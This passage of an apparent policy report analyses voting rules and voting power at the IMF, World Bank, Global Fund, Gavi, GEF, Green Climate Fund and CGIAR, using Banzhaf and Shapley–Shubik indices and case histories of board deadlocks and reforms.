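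Discontent over votes probably contributed to China's decision to found its own bank, but cannot fully explain it. Asia needed more infrastructure than existing lenders were financing. China had savings to invest and construction companies that were looking for work abroad, and it wanted more influence over its neighbours. It might have wanted its own bank even with a fair share of the World Bank's votes. Britain, France and Germany also joined as founders, although they already had more than enough say at the World Bank.

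The AIIB's rules suggest that China objected more to its own share at the World Bank than to weighted voting. Votes at the AIIB still depend mainly on shares, although basic votes make up 12% of the total, over twice the World Bank's figure. The New Development Bank, which Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa opened in 2015, departed further from the World Bank's model by giving its five founders equal votes even though their economies differ greatly in size.

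The countries that founded the two new banks have not replaced the World Bank with them. China bought more World Bank shares after 2018. In September 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the BRICS group, which has grown beyond those five countries, again called for reform of the IMF and World Bank, according to Al-Monitor's *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026). The new banks may have given China some leverage in the 2018 negotiations, since other members had a reason to keep it interested in the World Bank, but any such leverage did not last into the next two reviews.

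Malawi cannot make the same threat because it lacks the capital to found a bank. The 46 least developed countries have instead proposed that the United Nations review how the international financial institutions are run. Before the 2025 review ended, Emma Burgisser of the charity Christian Aid, quoted by the Bretton Woods Project, said governments should return to this proposal if the Bank failed again. But the United Nations has no power to change the Bank's shares or IMF quotas.

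## Measuring voting power and the risk of deadlock

Governments have spent years arguing over small changes in their voting shares at the IMF and the World Bank. But a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to how often its vote changes a result, because that also depends on the decision threshold and on how the other votes are divided.

### Power in a body of three

*Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) gives an example in which two members, A and B, each have 49% of the votes and a third, C, has 2%. If a proposal needs more than half of the votes, no member can pass it alone, but any two can pass it together. C therefore has as much power as A or B.

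If the threshold rises to two-thirds, C has no power, because A and B can pass a proposal without C, and neither can pass one with only C's support. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, gives a real example from the council of the European Economic Community, where Luxembourg's one vote could never make a difference before 1973. Proposals normally needed 12 of the 17 votes, so Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11. They never could, because those five countries had four or two votes each, and their votes always added up to an even number.

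The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. If *n* members each vote yes or no, there are 2ⁿ possible voting patterns. A member is critical in a pattern if the proposal passes but would fail without that member's yes. If η*ᵢ* is the number of patterns in which member *i* is critical, then

Banzhaf index of *i* = η*ᵢ* / (η₁ + η₂ + … + η*ₙ*)

The index gives each member's share of power but not how easily the whole body can decide. For that, the sociologist James Coleman proposed the power to act in 1971. If ω is the number of patterns in which a proposal passes, then

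power to act = ω / 2ⁿ

With three members there are eight patterns:

| Voting yes | Votes | Critical if more than half is needed | Critical if two-thirds is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | fails | fails |
| A | 49% | fails | fails |
| B | 49% | fails | fails |
| C | 2% | fails | fails |
| A and B | 98% | A, B | A, B |
| A and C | 51% | A, C | fails |
| B and C | 51% | B, C | fails |
| A, B and C | 100% | nobody | A, B |

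When a proposal needs more than half of the votes, each of the three members is critical twice, out of a total of six, so each has a Banzhaf index of one-third. The proposal passes in four of the eight possible voting patterns, so the power to act is 50%. When it needs two-thirds, A and B are each critical twice and C is never critical, so their indices are one-half, one-half and zero. The proposal then passes in only two patterns, so the power to act falls to 25%.

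If the members require unanimity, only the last pattern passes, and all three are critical in it. Each has an index of one-third, as under simple majority, but the power to act falls to 12.5%. A Banzhaf index is therefore of little use unless the power to act is reported with it.

### The IMF at different thresholds

Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, applied both measures to the IMF's Board of Governors, where each of the 191 members casts its own votes. The number of possible patterns is about 3 followed by 57 zeros, so Petróczy used an algorithm that avoids listing them one by one. The study kept every country's votes as they are now and calculated all the Banzhaf indices at each threshold from 50% to 87%. Some of the results are:

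| Member | Voting share | Banzhaf index at 50% | Banzhaf index at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0.09% |
| Nigeria | 0.52% | 0.48% | 0.83% |
| India | 2.63% | 2.43% | 2.73% |
| Germany | 5.31% | 4.84% | 2.90% |
| China | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.90% |
| Japan | 6.14% | 5.54% | 2.90% |
| United States | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.90% |

When decisions require a 50% majority, the United States has far more power than its share of the votes, and every other country in the table has slightly less. If the other 190 members vote independently, many of their votes cancel out, and a single large block often settles the result. Leech calculated that the United States, with its 1999 share of 17.55%, would be decisive in 76% of such decisions, compared with 17% for Japan.

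Petróczy then looked for the threshold at which power comes closest to voting shares. The total difference between the two across all members is smallest at 59%. The sum of squared differences, which gives more weight to large ones, is smallest at 58%. The largest proportional gap for any member is also smallest at 58%, and this measure takes account of small countries, whose differences barely affect the totals. At 58%, the United States has a Banzhaf index of 16.93%, and every member's index is within about 3% of its voting share.

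The higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach. Only 26.16% of voting patterns pass at a 58% threshold and 23.28% at 59%, compared with about half under a simple majority.

Raising the threshold for ordinary decisions to 58% would increase Malawi's voting power by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Poorer countries might gain more as a group, which the index for single members does not measure. Emerging and developing economies hold about 40% of the votes and now need half of the votes cast to block an ordinary decision. At a 58% threshold, a little over 42% of all votes would be enough, so they would need only one or two allies among the rich countries.

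Matching power to votes, as Petróczy aims to do, also treats the present vote shares as fair. A 58% threshold would give China power in line with its 6.08% of the votes, even though that share is small relative to its economy.

A country's voting power doesn't always move in the same direction as its share of votes. According to Petróczy's review of earlier work, a 1980 study by Jacob Dreyer and Andrew Schotter found that a proposed change in IMF votes would have reduced the voting shares of 38 countries while increasing their power as measured by the Banzhaf index.

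The US advantage at the 50% threshold has lasted through several rounds of reform. Leech calculated a US index of 25.40% for 1999, and Kurz calculated 24.26% using the 2015 votes. *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF* (Leech and Leech, 2012) compared 2006 with 2012 and found that reforms meant to strengthen poor and emerging countries had disappointingly small effects.

These figures describe the governors, but the Executive Board takes most ordinary decisions. It has fewer, larger blocks of votes, so the results differ slightly. In 1999 the US index on the board was 22.27%, about three points lower than among the governors.

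### Why the American veto does not show in the index

In the last column of the table, the United States and Japan have the same index, even though at 85% the United States can block any proposal alone and Japan cannot.

If members vote at random, a proposal almost never reaches 85%, and when it does, the margin is usually so narrow that losing Japan's 6% would defeat it. The United States is critical in every combination of votes that passes a proposal, and Japan in nearly every one, so their shares of all the critical cases are almost equal.

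Two more of Coleman's measures separate blocking power from the power to get things done. A member's power to prevent action is the share of passing patterns that it could defeat by switching to no (η*ᵢ*/ω). Its power to initiate action is the share of failing patterns that it could rescue by switching to yes (η*ᵢ*/(2ⁿ − ω)). Leech calculated both from the 1999 votes:

| Threshold | Power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent |
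|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% | 17% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% | 41% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 99.99% | 3.3% | 79% |
| 85% | 0.0012% | 100% | 0.0012% | 99.8% |

At 85%, only about one pattern in 80,000 passes. The United States can stop everything and start almost nothing.

Japan's 99.8% is much less useful than the American 100%, because real proposals rarely pass by a narrow margin. The 2023 quota increase, for example, passed with 92.86% of the votes. If Japan had voted no, support would still have been almost 87%. A member needed nearly 8% of the votes to block the increase alone, and only the United States had that many.

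In 1943, during the negotiations that created the IMF, the Americans wanted a threshold of four-fifths for major decisions. They expected to have 33% of the votes, which would give them a veto. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side, wrote that the rule would limit their power to obtain changes they wanted as much as it would help them stop changes they did not want. Leech's figures support this point. Leech concluded that the IMF should take all decisions by simple majority and that the United States should favour this in its own interest.

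The conclusion holds only if a government minds missing a change it wants about as much as suffering one it opposes. Rablen (2018) studied the negotiations over voting rules in the European Union's Lisbon Treaty and estimated that heads of government gave losses 4.4 times as much weight as gains. This is a reason to expect high thresholds wherever the future members write the rules. Rablen treats the extra weight on losses as a bias that leads heads of government to create too much blocking power, but some caution is sensible when a decision is hard to reverse, as a permanent change in voting shares is.

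Leech also calculated how many votes the United States would need for its Banzhaf index to equal its actual voting share of 17.55%. It would need 14.06% for ordinary decisions, but almost 70% for decisions that require an 85% majority. With that share, the United States could pass every ordinary decision alone. The index is therefore a poor basis for setting votes in a body that uses very high thresholds.

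### How easily proposals pass at the Global Fund

The same method works for a board with equal votes, such as the Global Fund's. When all 20 voting members are present, a disputed proposal needs seven of the ten votes in each bloc to pass.

A bloc of ten has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 voting patterns. The number with at least seven yes votes is

120 (exactly seven) + 45 (eight) + 10 (nine) + 1 (ten) = 176

So one bloc approves in 176/1,024 = 17.2% of patterns. Both blocs have to approve, and the model treats them as independent, so the Board's power to act is

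(176/1,024)² = 2.95%

If the Board counted all the votes together and required two-thirds, a proposal would need 14 of 20. Of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns of yes and no votes, 60,460 (5.77%) have at least 14 yes votes. Under a simple majority of 11, 431,910 patterns (41.2%) would pass the proposal.

The Global Fund's no-objection rule for refusing money gives a very different result. A proposal not to fund a grant passes unless at least four members of each bloc object. If each member is as likely to object as not, three or fewer members of a bloc object in 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 of the 1,024 possible patterns, and four or more object in the other 848, or 82.8%. Both blocs reach four objections in (848/1,024)² = 68.6% of combined patterns, so the proposal passes in the remaining 31.4%.

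On this measure, a refusal is more than ten times as likely to pass as an ordinary proposal. Under the no-objection procedure, an ordinary proposal passes only if fewer than four members of each bloc object, so its probability is again 2.95%.

Gavi needs 18 of its 27 votes when every member votes yes or no. That happens in 8,192,524 of 134,217,728 patterns, or 6.1%. The existing rules then compare as follows:

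| Rule | Power to act |
|---|---|
| IMF, more than half of the votes | about 50% |
| Global Fund, refusal of funding without enough objections | 31.4% |
| Gavi, two-thirds of all members | 6.1% |
| IMF, 70% of the votes (1999 figures) | 3.2% |
| Global Fund, two-thirds of each bloc | 2.95% |
| IMF, 85% of the votes (1999 figures) | 0.0012% |

The Banzhaf index does not help in choosing among voting rules for the Global Fund. Every member has an index of 5% under the present rule, and would still have 5% if the Board counted all votes together and required either two-thirds or a simple majority. But the rules differ greatly in how well they protect one bloc from the other. Suppose all ten donors support a proposal and the implementers vote at random. The proposal passes in 17.2% of voting patterns under the present rule, 82.8% under the two-thirds rule (14 of 20 votes), and 99.9% under simple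 majority. The present rule protects each bloc most, but as a result the Board's power to act is low.

### What coin tosses leave out

All these figures are calculated as if each vote were an independent toss of a fair coin. But members of real boards vote with their allies and settle most disagreements beforehand. The Global Fund's recent list of 45 Board decisions includes no rejected proposals, which would be practically impossible if each proposal had a 2.95% chance of passing.

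The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis made this objection to power indices in general, arguing that we can learn nothing about how members decide from a method that ignores what they want. Leech (2002), in *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting rule*, explained that the coin tosses represent each member's right to vote either way, not how members behave. Weighting all voting patterns equally separates the effect of the rule from that of current politics, which matters because a constitution has to last longer than the alliances that exist when governments write it.

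That is a good defence of using the figures to compare rules, but it does not support Leech's stronger claim that the 85% threshold makes the IMF ineffective, since that depends on how often governments actually disagree.

The table varies the assumptions about how members vote to show which comparisons are reliable. Members first vote at random, then each votes yes with a probability of 80% or 90%, and finally each bloc votes as a unit, with one coin toss deciding the vote of all ten donors and another deciding the vote of all ten implementers.

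| Global Fund rule | Random votes | 80% likely to vote yes | 90% likely to vote yes | Each bloc votes as a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of each bloc | 2.95% | 77.3% | 97.5% | 25% |
| Two-thirds of all 20 | 5.77% | 91.3% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Simple majority of all 20 | 41.2% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 25% |

If members usually agree before a vote, proposals are likely to pass under every rule, and the chance of passing differs much less between rules. The ranking stays the same, because any proposal that wins two-thirds of each bloc also wins two-thirds of the whole Board, and therefore a simple majority. When the blocs vote as units, all three rules give the same result. A split of ten against ten fails under each of them, so a proposal passes only if both blocs want it. Changing the threshold would then not prevent deadlock between a united donor bloc and a united implementer bloc.

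Bloc voting makes the imbalance worse for refusals under the no-objection rule. A refusal that all donors support and all implementers oppose passes, because nobody in the donor bloc objects.

The power to act can be used to show how much agreement a rule requires and how that changes with the threshold or the number of blocs, but not to predict how often a board will deadlock, how long a negotiation will take, or whether a given proposal will pass. It also counts every failed proposal as a loss of power, even though some deserve to fail. Coleman recognised that a constitution may make decisions difficult on purpose to protect a minority, while a body facing emergencies needs to act easily.

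The figures also leave out power that members use before a vote. *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech's study of company shareholders, notes that large investors often influence managers privately, so voting records reveal little about their power. The same may be true of members of international boards. The IMF, like the World Bank, rarely votes, but Leech argues that voting strength still shapes bargaining at the IMF. This seems right. If so, the effects of a difficult voting rule will appear mainly in proposals that members weaken or never make.

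Researchers can include real alliances in the model, but the results then depend on which alliances they assume. Petróczy's review describes a model by Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues in which IMF members were more willing to side with some countries than with others. At the 85% threshold, this model gave the group of countries represented by the Netherlands more power than the United States, even though only the United States has a veto. That makes the measure hard to use for designing rules.

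### The dispute over bodies with one large member

The main alternative to the Banzhaf index is the Shapley–Shubik index, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed in 1954. It assumes that members join the yes side one at a time. The member whose votes take the total over the threshold is pivotal, and a member's index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal. According to *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019), the Shapley–Shubik index treats all orders as equally likely, while the Banzhaf index treats all combinations of members as equally likely.

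The two indices often give similar results, but not when one member is much larger than the rest. Petróczy illustrates this with a body in which one member has 20% of the votes, very many small members share the other 80% equally, and a proposal needs half the votes to pass.

The Banzhaf model assumes that each small member votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. When there are many small members, close to half will vote yes, which gives the proposal about 40% of the votes. It then passes if the large member adds its 20% and fails otherwise. As the number of small members grows, the large member decides almost every vote and its index approaches 100%. With 300 small members, the index is 99.89%.

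Under the Shapley–Shubik model, the large member is equally likely to join at any point in the order. It is pivotal if the members before it hold between 30% and 50% of the votes. Those members could hold anything from 0% to 80%, so the large member's chance of being pivotal is 20/80, or 25%.

*Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) gives a general version of this result. Large members' power cannot far exceed their share of the votes when measured by the Shapley–Shubik index, but there is no limit to how many times that share it can be when measured by the Banzhaf index.

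Estimates of voting power differ even more when other indices are included. For one body of four members, *The power of the largest player* (2018) reports that the largest member has 50% of the power on the Banzhaf index, 58% on Shapley–Shubik, 40% on a third index, and 100% on a fourth.

For the IMF, Kurz calculated both indices exactly from the votes of 2015:

| | Voting share | Banzhaf at 50% | Shapley–Shubik at 50% | Banzhaf at 85% | Shapley–Shubik at 85% |
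|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.74% | 24.26% | 19.53% | 2.85% | 18.93% |
| Japan | 6.23% | 5.49% | 6.25% | 2.85% | 6.51% |
| Malawi | 0.057% | 0.052% | 0.054% | 0.093% | 0.053% |

At a 50% threshold, both indices give the United States a larger share of power than its share of votes, though they differ on how much larger. At an 85% threshold the indices disagree, and the claim that a high threshold makes members' power more equal holds only on the Banzhaf index.

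Leech prefers the Banzhaf index for reasons that go back to Coleman. The Shapley–Shubik index comes from a theory of bargaining in which the winners divide a prize among themselves, whereas most votes are about an action that affects everyone, whether they voted for it or not. The Shapley–Shubik index also weights coalitions differently by size without a clear reason. Boards that allocate money fall between these two cases. They divide a fixed sum, but the members who vote for the Global Fund's formula cannot keep the money from those who vote against it.

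Leech also tested the indices on a large sample of British companies. Case studies and expert opinion show roughly when a large shareholder controls a company without owning half of it, and a good index should give that shareholder a value close to 100%. The Banzhaf index passed this test, but the Shapley–Shubik index did not. Petróczy cites this result as a reason for using only the Banzhaf index.

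The test may not carry over to the IMF. Independent coin tosses are a good model of thousands of small shareholders who never meet, but finance ministers consult each other constantly, and many vote with their allies. The Shapley–Shubik index fits the IMF better because it also describes members who all have the same probability of voting yes, which could be anything from zero to one. Under this assumption, broad agreement is common, and a proposal that reaches 85% often does so with votes to spare, as the 2023 quota increase did. A member with a veto can still block such a proposal, but Japan, which lacks one, usually cannot.

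The Shapley–Shubik figures therefore seem the better guide to relative power for decisions that need an 85% majority. For ordinary decisions, relative power probably lies between the figures the two indices give. The choice of index makes no difference for the Global Fund or Gavi, where every voting member has one vote and therefore equal power under both.

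## Voting rules that combine country blocs with financial weight

A member's vote at the IMF depends almost entirely on how much it pays, while at the Global Fund payment has no effect on votes. Other institutions have tried to give weight to both countries and money. The Global Environment Facility (GEF) counts a disputed vote twice, once by country and once by contributions. The Green Climate Fund (GCF) gives developed and developing countries equal numbers of seats, and it had no voting procedure until 2019. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, gives most of the votes on its main council to funders and reserves the rest for developing countries. All three prefer consensus, so their voting rules matter mainly when members cannot agree.

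### Two counts at the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries under several international treaties. It began in 1991 as a pilot programme at the World Bank. When governments made it permanent, donors wanted votes weighted by money, as at the Bank, and developing countries wanted one vote each, as at the United Nations. Under the founding Instrument of 1994, votes are counted both ways.

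The Council of the Global Environment Facility (GEF) has 32 seats, many of them shared by a group of countries called a constituency. Developing countries have 16 seats, developed countries 14, and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union two. If the Council cannot reach consensus, any member may call for a formal vote. A proposal then needs a "double weighted majority", which is the support of both 60% of participating countries and countries that have together provided 60% of contributions.

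The division of seats therefore determines who speaks in the Council but not who wins a vote. Each Council member casts the votes of the countries they represent and, unlike an IMF director, may cast them separately if those countries disagree.

Suppose the GEF has 184 participating countries, the number the GCF Independent Evaluation Unit gave in a 2023 comparison of international funds. Sixty per cent of them is 111. A proposal has the support of 120 countries, including donors that have provided 55% of the money:

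| Count | In favour | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 120 of 184 (65%) | 111 | wins |
| Contributions | 55% | 60% | loses |

The proposal fails with the support of 120 countries that provided 55% of the money. If one more donor, with 6% of contributions, switches to supporting it, the proposal passes with 121 countries and 61% of the money. Donors that have provided 95% of the money also cannot pass a proposal if only 80 countries agree with them.

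Either 74 countries or donors with more than 40% of contributions can block a proposal. No donor has provided close to 40%, so none can block a proposal alone, but a handful of the largest can do so together. World Bank members declined to adopt this kind of double majority for choosing their president.

The GEF counts contributions cumulatively, back to its pilot programme. A donor that stops contributing keeps its voting weight, which shrinks only as others contribute more. At Gavi, by contrast, a donor government without a current pledge loses its seat. The GEF's rule rewards past contributions, but a country that becomes a large donor late must wait a long time for its votes to catch up.

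The Council seems never to have held a formal vote under this rule.

### Why one objection was enough at the Green Climate Fund

Governments set up the Green Climate Fund (GCF) in 2010, under the UN climate treaty, to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. Its Board has 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing countries. Of the developing-country seats, Africa, the Asia-Pacific region, and Latin America and the Caribbean have three each. The small island states and the least developed countries have one each, and the last goes to developing countries outside these groups.

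Contributions to the Green Climate Fund (GCF) do not bring votes on its Board, and donors as a group have half the seats regardless of how much they give. In 2014, developed-country members asked for votes in proportion to what each country paid, but developing-country members refused, according to *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (Bose, 2019), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network.

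The Green Climate Fund's founding document requires its Board to decide by consensus and to develop a procedure for cases where consensus fails. The staff prepared options in the Fund's *Decision-Making Procedure for the Board in the Absence of Consensus* (2015). But the Board could adopt such a procedure only by consensus, so any member could keep its veto by objecting.

In July 2018 the Board met for four days in Songdo, South Korea, with 11 funding proposals worth nearly $1 billion to consider. It approved none of them. Down To Earth reported that arguments about process kept the Board from discussing them.

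Political turmoil kept one co-chair, Paul Oquist, in Nicaragua, so the other, Lennart Båge of Sweden, ran the meeting alone. Developing-country members complained that nobody had properly consulted them on the agenda. The board took nearly two days to agree on one, according to Climate Home News' *Board meeting turns 'toxic' as UN climate fund runs low*.

The members also disagreed about the next round of fundraising. Developed countries wanted certain policies in place before it started, including a rule for deciding without consensus. Developing countries wanted to start without delay because the money was running out. The American member insisted that the process be "donor-driven", which was poorly received because the United States had already made clear that it would give nothing more (Climate Home News' *8 takeaways from the Green Climate Fund meltdown*). On the last day the executive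 director, Howard Bamsey, resigned for personal reasons. The Board agreed on a financial plan, but the portfolio stayed at 76 projects, according to the Green Climate Fund's (2018) press release.

Because consensus applied to the agenda as well as to the projects, a member that wanted something on fundraising could hold up everything else to get it. But the quarrel in Songdo was roughly between the two halves of the 24-member Board, so any voting rule that protected each half from the other would probably also have led to deadlock.

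Three months later, in Bahrain, the United States alone vetoed a Chinese bid for a green development loan, according to *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019). At the same meeting, the Board agreed to start the fundraising round, but Devex reported that it could not agree on a voting procedure.

### The fallback vote of 2019

Donors then made their new contributions conditional on a voting rule. Developing countries were divided. Small island states wanted money to move faster, while Saudi Arabia opposed any vote.

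The best argument for keeping the veto appears in the Green Climate Fund's *Report of the twenty-third meeting of the Board* (2019). One member said that developing-country members had far fewer resources to review the large volume of Board papers, and often discovered serious problems only at the meeting itself. A veto lets such a member stop a decision they have had no time to study. A member on the other side argued that objectors need not give a reason under consensus, whereas the prospect of a vote would make people explain themselves.

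The co-chairs proposed a decision threshold of two-thirds of the whole Board and two-thirds of each bloc, much like the Global Fund's rule. The American member wanted 75% of the Board. France and China preferred a lower threshold, and Egypt wanted any three members of a bloc to be able to stop a policy. Eight members left to settle the issue and returned at about 3 a.m. on 9 July.

Under the compromise, a proposal passes if four-fifths of the members present and voting support it, unless at least four developed-country members or at least four developing-country members vote against it. When all 24 members vote yes or no, a proposal needs 20 votes, so any five members can block it. Four can block it only if they all come from the same bloc, and three cannot block it.

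This is a great deal stricter than the co-chairs' proposal. The table gives the power to act under each rule, and then the chance of passing if each member is 90% likely to vote yes:

| Rule for 24 members | Random votes | 90% likely to vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Every member must agree | 0.000006% | 8% |
| Fallback vote adopted in 2019 | 0.07% | 90% |
| Co-chairs' proposal | 3.8% | 99% |

The right-hand column shows what the Board gained from the fallback vote. If members mostly agree but one or two usually object to something, a unanimity rule stops nearly every proposal, while the fallback vote lets most of them through. The fallback does very little for a deeply divided Board (left-hand column).

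Reaching a vote is also hard. The co-chairs, one from each bloc, must jointly find that all efforts at consensus have failed. If any member disputes the finding, it needs a four-fifths majority too. And the procedure leaves out several kinds of decision:

- policies that would shut particular developing countries out of any type of finance the GCF offers
- contribution policies that would let donors restrict their money to a region or sector
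- changes to the voting procedure itself
- most decisions that the Board takes between meetings

A single member can still block any of the first three and delay the last. This is a significant exception. In *The Deciding Factor*, Hopkins and Rastogi (2023) counted many decisions between meetings in 2020 and 2021, some of them on policy.

The Green Climate Fund's Board has a separate procedure for appointments. Members vote in secret rounds until one candidate has two-thirds of the ballots. The Board originally had to confirm the winner by consensus, so any member could block the appointment. In *B.32/10*, the Board changed this so that if a member still objects after further talks, it uses its ordinary voting procedure for when consensus fails.

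The least developed countries lost most from the reform. A single seat represented 47 of them, and until 2019 their representative could block any decision. To block one now, the representative needs three allies from the developing-country bloc, while a united African or Latin American group needs only one. Jeremiah Sokan of Liberia raised this objection before the Board adopted the rule but did not block it.

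### The vote in use

The Board does not seem to have used the new procedure to decide a disputed policy or project. Its one recorded vote was about whether it was time to vote (Bose 2021, *Green Fund Board wrangles over decision-making procedures*).

In June 2021 the members disagreed over a framework for measuring the results of projects. The American member said that they had exhausted all efforts at consensus. The co-chairs asked six members to negotiate. After hearing that the six had made progress but not finished, the co-chairs found that there was still room to talk. Developed-country members objected, so the co-chairs put their finding to a vote. Twelve members supported it, eight opposed it and four abstained.

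Twelve votes were well short of four-fifths, so the Board had neither confirmed that talks should go on nor found that they were over. Several developing-country members also thought the vote improper, because they understood the procedure to cover only a finding that consensus *had* failed. Wael Aboulmagd of Egypt complained that the vote had taken the Board "back to square one". The small group resumed its work, and the Board adopted the framework on the last day.

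Approvals of projects have grown a lot since 2018:

| Date | Projects approved in total | Value |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 76 | |
| July 2019 | 111 | $5.2 billion |
| December 2022 | 209 | $11.4 billion |
| March 2026 | 354 | over $20 billion |

Funding approved by the Green Climate Fund's Board has grown unevenly. In 2022 the Board approved only 19 proposals, worth $1.42 billion (Schalatek, *The Green Climate Fund*, 2026). In 2025 it approved a record $3.26 billion (Green Climate Fund, *15th Report of the GCF to COP*), and in October 2026 the total for the year again passed $3 billion (Green Climate Fund, *GCF financing tops USD 3 billion for consecutive record year*, 2026).

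Policies have moved much more slowly than projects. The Independent Evaluation Unit found in 2023 that guidance on adaptation had taken 61 months from the Board's request to its approval, and a revised framework for accrediting partner organisations 54 months. In its survey of Board members, advisers, staff and observers, 96% of respondents said the Board needed to take decisions faster. (There were only 50 responses, and more of them came from developed-country members and advisers than from developing-country ones.)

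The evaluators concluded that equal numbers give the Board legitimacy but make it less efficient. They also identified other causes of the inefficiency. The Board handles matters that other organisations leave to their staff, and its committees often stall. Many developing-country members come from environment ministries and also negotiate at UN climate conferences, while most developed-country members come from finance or foreign ministries, so the two sides arrive with different ideas of what the GCF is for.

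### CGIAR and the allocation of research money

CGIAR comes closest to being an established board that allocates scientific resources. Its centres breed crops and study livestock, fisheries, water and food policy, mostly to benefit farmers in poorer countries. It was founded in 1971 and for decades was an informal group of donors, each choosing which centres to support, so nobody could set priorities for the whole network or stop centres from duplicating work.

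A reform of CGIAR around 2010 created a common fund and a Fund Council to oversee it. Eight of the council's 22 seats went to developing countries and regional organisations. In 2016 a new System Council replaced it, with up to 15 voting members representing funders and five representing developing countries, one from each of five regions. Later changes, called One CGIAR, brought the centres under more unified management, though they remain separate legal bodies.

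The reforms made the network easier to steer, but they reduced the share of seats held by developing countries, its intended beneficiaries, from a little over a third (counting the regional organisations) to a quarter.

CGIAR's System Council works by consensus and votes only as a last resort. If each member had one vote, the 15 funders among its 20 members could meet any threshold up to 75% without a developing-country vote, so consensus protects the five developing-country members better than a headcount would. A developing-country member that gives up its veto at the GCF still belongs to a bloc that can stop a proposal with four votes, but one that did so at CGIAR would have much less protection.

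Hopkins and Rastogi summarise a theory that boards of contributors may be more efficient, while boards that include other affected groups may be more legitimate. CGIAR's council is close to a board of contributors. There is a fair argument for this in research, where funders pay for results that may take 15 years and that anyone can use. But farmers and national research institutes know better than funders which crop diseases are spreading, and five seats are few to represent them all.

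Funders can also bypass the council by giving money to a chosen programme, centre or project rather than to the common pool. The council sets the overall research strategy but fully controls only the pooled money. Unlike a developing country with no research budget to spare, a funder that loses an argument in the council can still pay for the research it prefers, much as private donors do with restricted contributions to the Global Fund.

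### Whether an unused vote changes the bargaining

A fallback vote can help members reach agreement even if they never use it. A member with a veto can hold out for whatever it wants. If the other members can outvote it, it can get only changes to the text that they will accept, so it has a reason to say what it wants and settle early.

Some evidence from the GCF fits this. In October 2018 the United States blocked the Chinese loan. In 2021 it objected on human-rights grounds to an energy programme that included Ethiopia, but let the Board approve it. The 2019 procedure lists objecting without blocking approval as one of the options to try before a vote. The GCF Independent Evaluation Unit's *SPR Synthesis Topical Brief* also credited the voting procedure, along with new rules for decisions between meetings, with making the Board more efficient.

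But by 2021 the United States had a different administration, which was friendlier to the GCF. Members had also found ways to stand aside before 2019. During the election of a co-chair, one member read out a statement and left the room so that the others could agree. By July 2026 the United States, whose veto did most to prompt the reform, had left the Board.

The timing of approvals also fits the theory poorly. The portfolio grew from 76 projects to 111 between July 2018 and July 2019. The Board approved only ten of the 35 new projects at the meeting that adopted the vote, so it had approved about 25 while every member still had a veto. Approvals were weak in 2022, three years after the reform. Policy decisions did speed up that year, but the evaluators attributed much of this to the return of in-person meetings after the pandemic.

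The GEF has had its double majority since 1994, so it offers no before-and-after comparison. Its Council members report a high level of trust and common purpose, and they have apparently never needed the vote. The vote may help to keep them reasonable, but it is at least as likely that they don't need it because they trust each other, whatever the voting rule. CGIAR is no better as a test, because its council changed its membership, powers and procedures at the same time.

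The fallback vote has probably made a lone objection to a single project less effective at the GCF, which helps the country that wants the project. There is little sign that it has made disputes between developed and developing countries easier to settle, and no reason to expect it to, because either side can find four votes to block a decision. These disputes cause most of the long delays.

*GCF launches third replenishment process after heated wrangles* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that at the July 2026 meeting, for example, developed countries wanted to open the next fundraising round to new kinds of contributor and contribution. Developing countries saw this as a way for rich governments to escape their obligations. The Board postponed a decision on fees because it could not finish the discussion. It settled the fundraising dispute as it had settled the voting rule in 2019 and the results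 framework in 2021, by having a few members from each side meet separately to find a text both could accept.

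## What a shared seat gives the countries behind it

One person speaks for all the countries that share a seat, though they may differ in income, language and the diseases they face. How much each country benefits depends partly on the rules the group writes for itself and partly on how much time and help the shared representative has.

### How one person comes to speak for many countries

An older version of the Global Fund's *Operating Procedures of the Board and Committees* requires each constituency to have internal rules that authorise its Board member to speak and vote for it. Each constituency decides what its own rules contain. The EECA Constituency's *Operating Policies and Procedures* (2022) set out how 22 governments in Eastern Europe and Central Asia share a seat.

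These governments try to reach agreement. If they can't, they decide by simple majority, with one vote each. A country may send two delegates, one from government and one from civil society. The government delegate casts the country's vote, but the civil-society delegate may do so if nobody from the government can attend.

The group elects an alternate, who serves for two years and then normally becomes the Board member for another two. The two posts should alternate between Eastern Europe and Central Asia. New Board members have therefore had two years to learn the work, but have only two more to apply it. If all 22 countries took turns, each would hold the seat once every 44 years.

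The Board member must consult the other countries on key issues, and three small working groups follow the Board's three committees. The rules are less clear about whom the Board member answers to. Under one clause, no government can withdraw a Board member the constituency has elected, because that person now represents the whole region. Another covers what to do if a government recalls its official anyway. An official who expects to return to a national ministry has a reason to keep it happy.

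Only one person from the constituency may speak to the Board at a time. Under the Global Fund's *Board Membership and Participation Principles* (2002), other delegates may speak only at the Board member's request and in that member's place.

At the IMF and the World Bank, countries choose their own constituencies to gather enough votes to elect a director, and they hold a new election every two years. Many constituencies are regional, but not all. Dreher, Lang and Richert (2017), in *The Political Economy of International Finance Corporation Lending*, mention a Brazilian director at the World Bank who represented eight other countries, including Colombia, Haiti and the Philippines.

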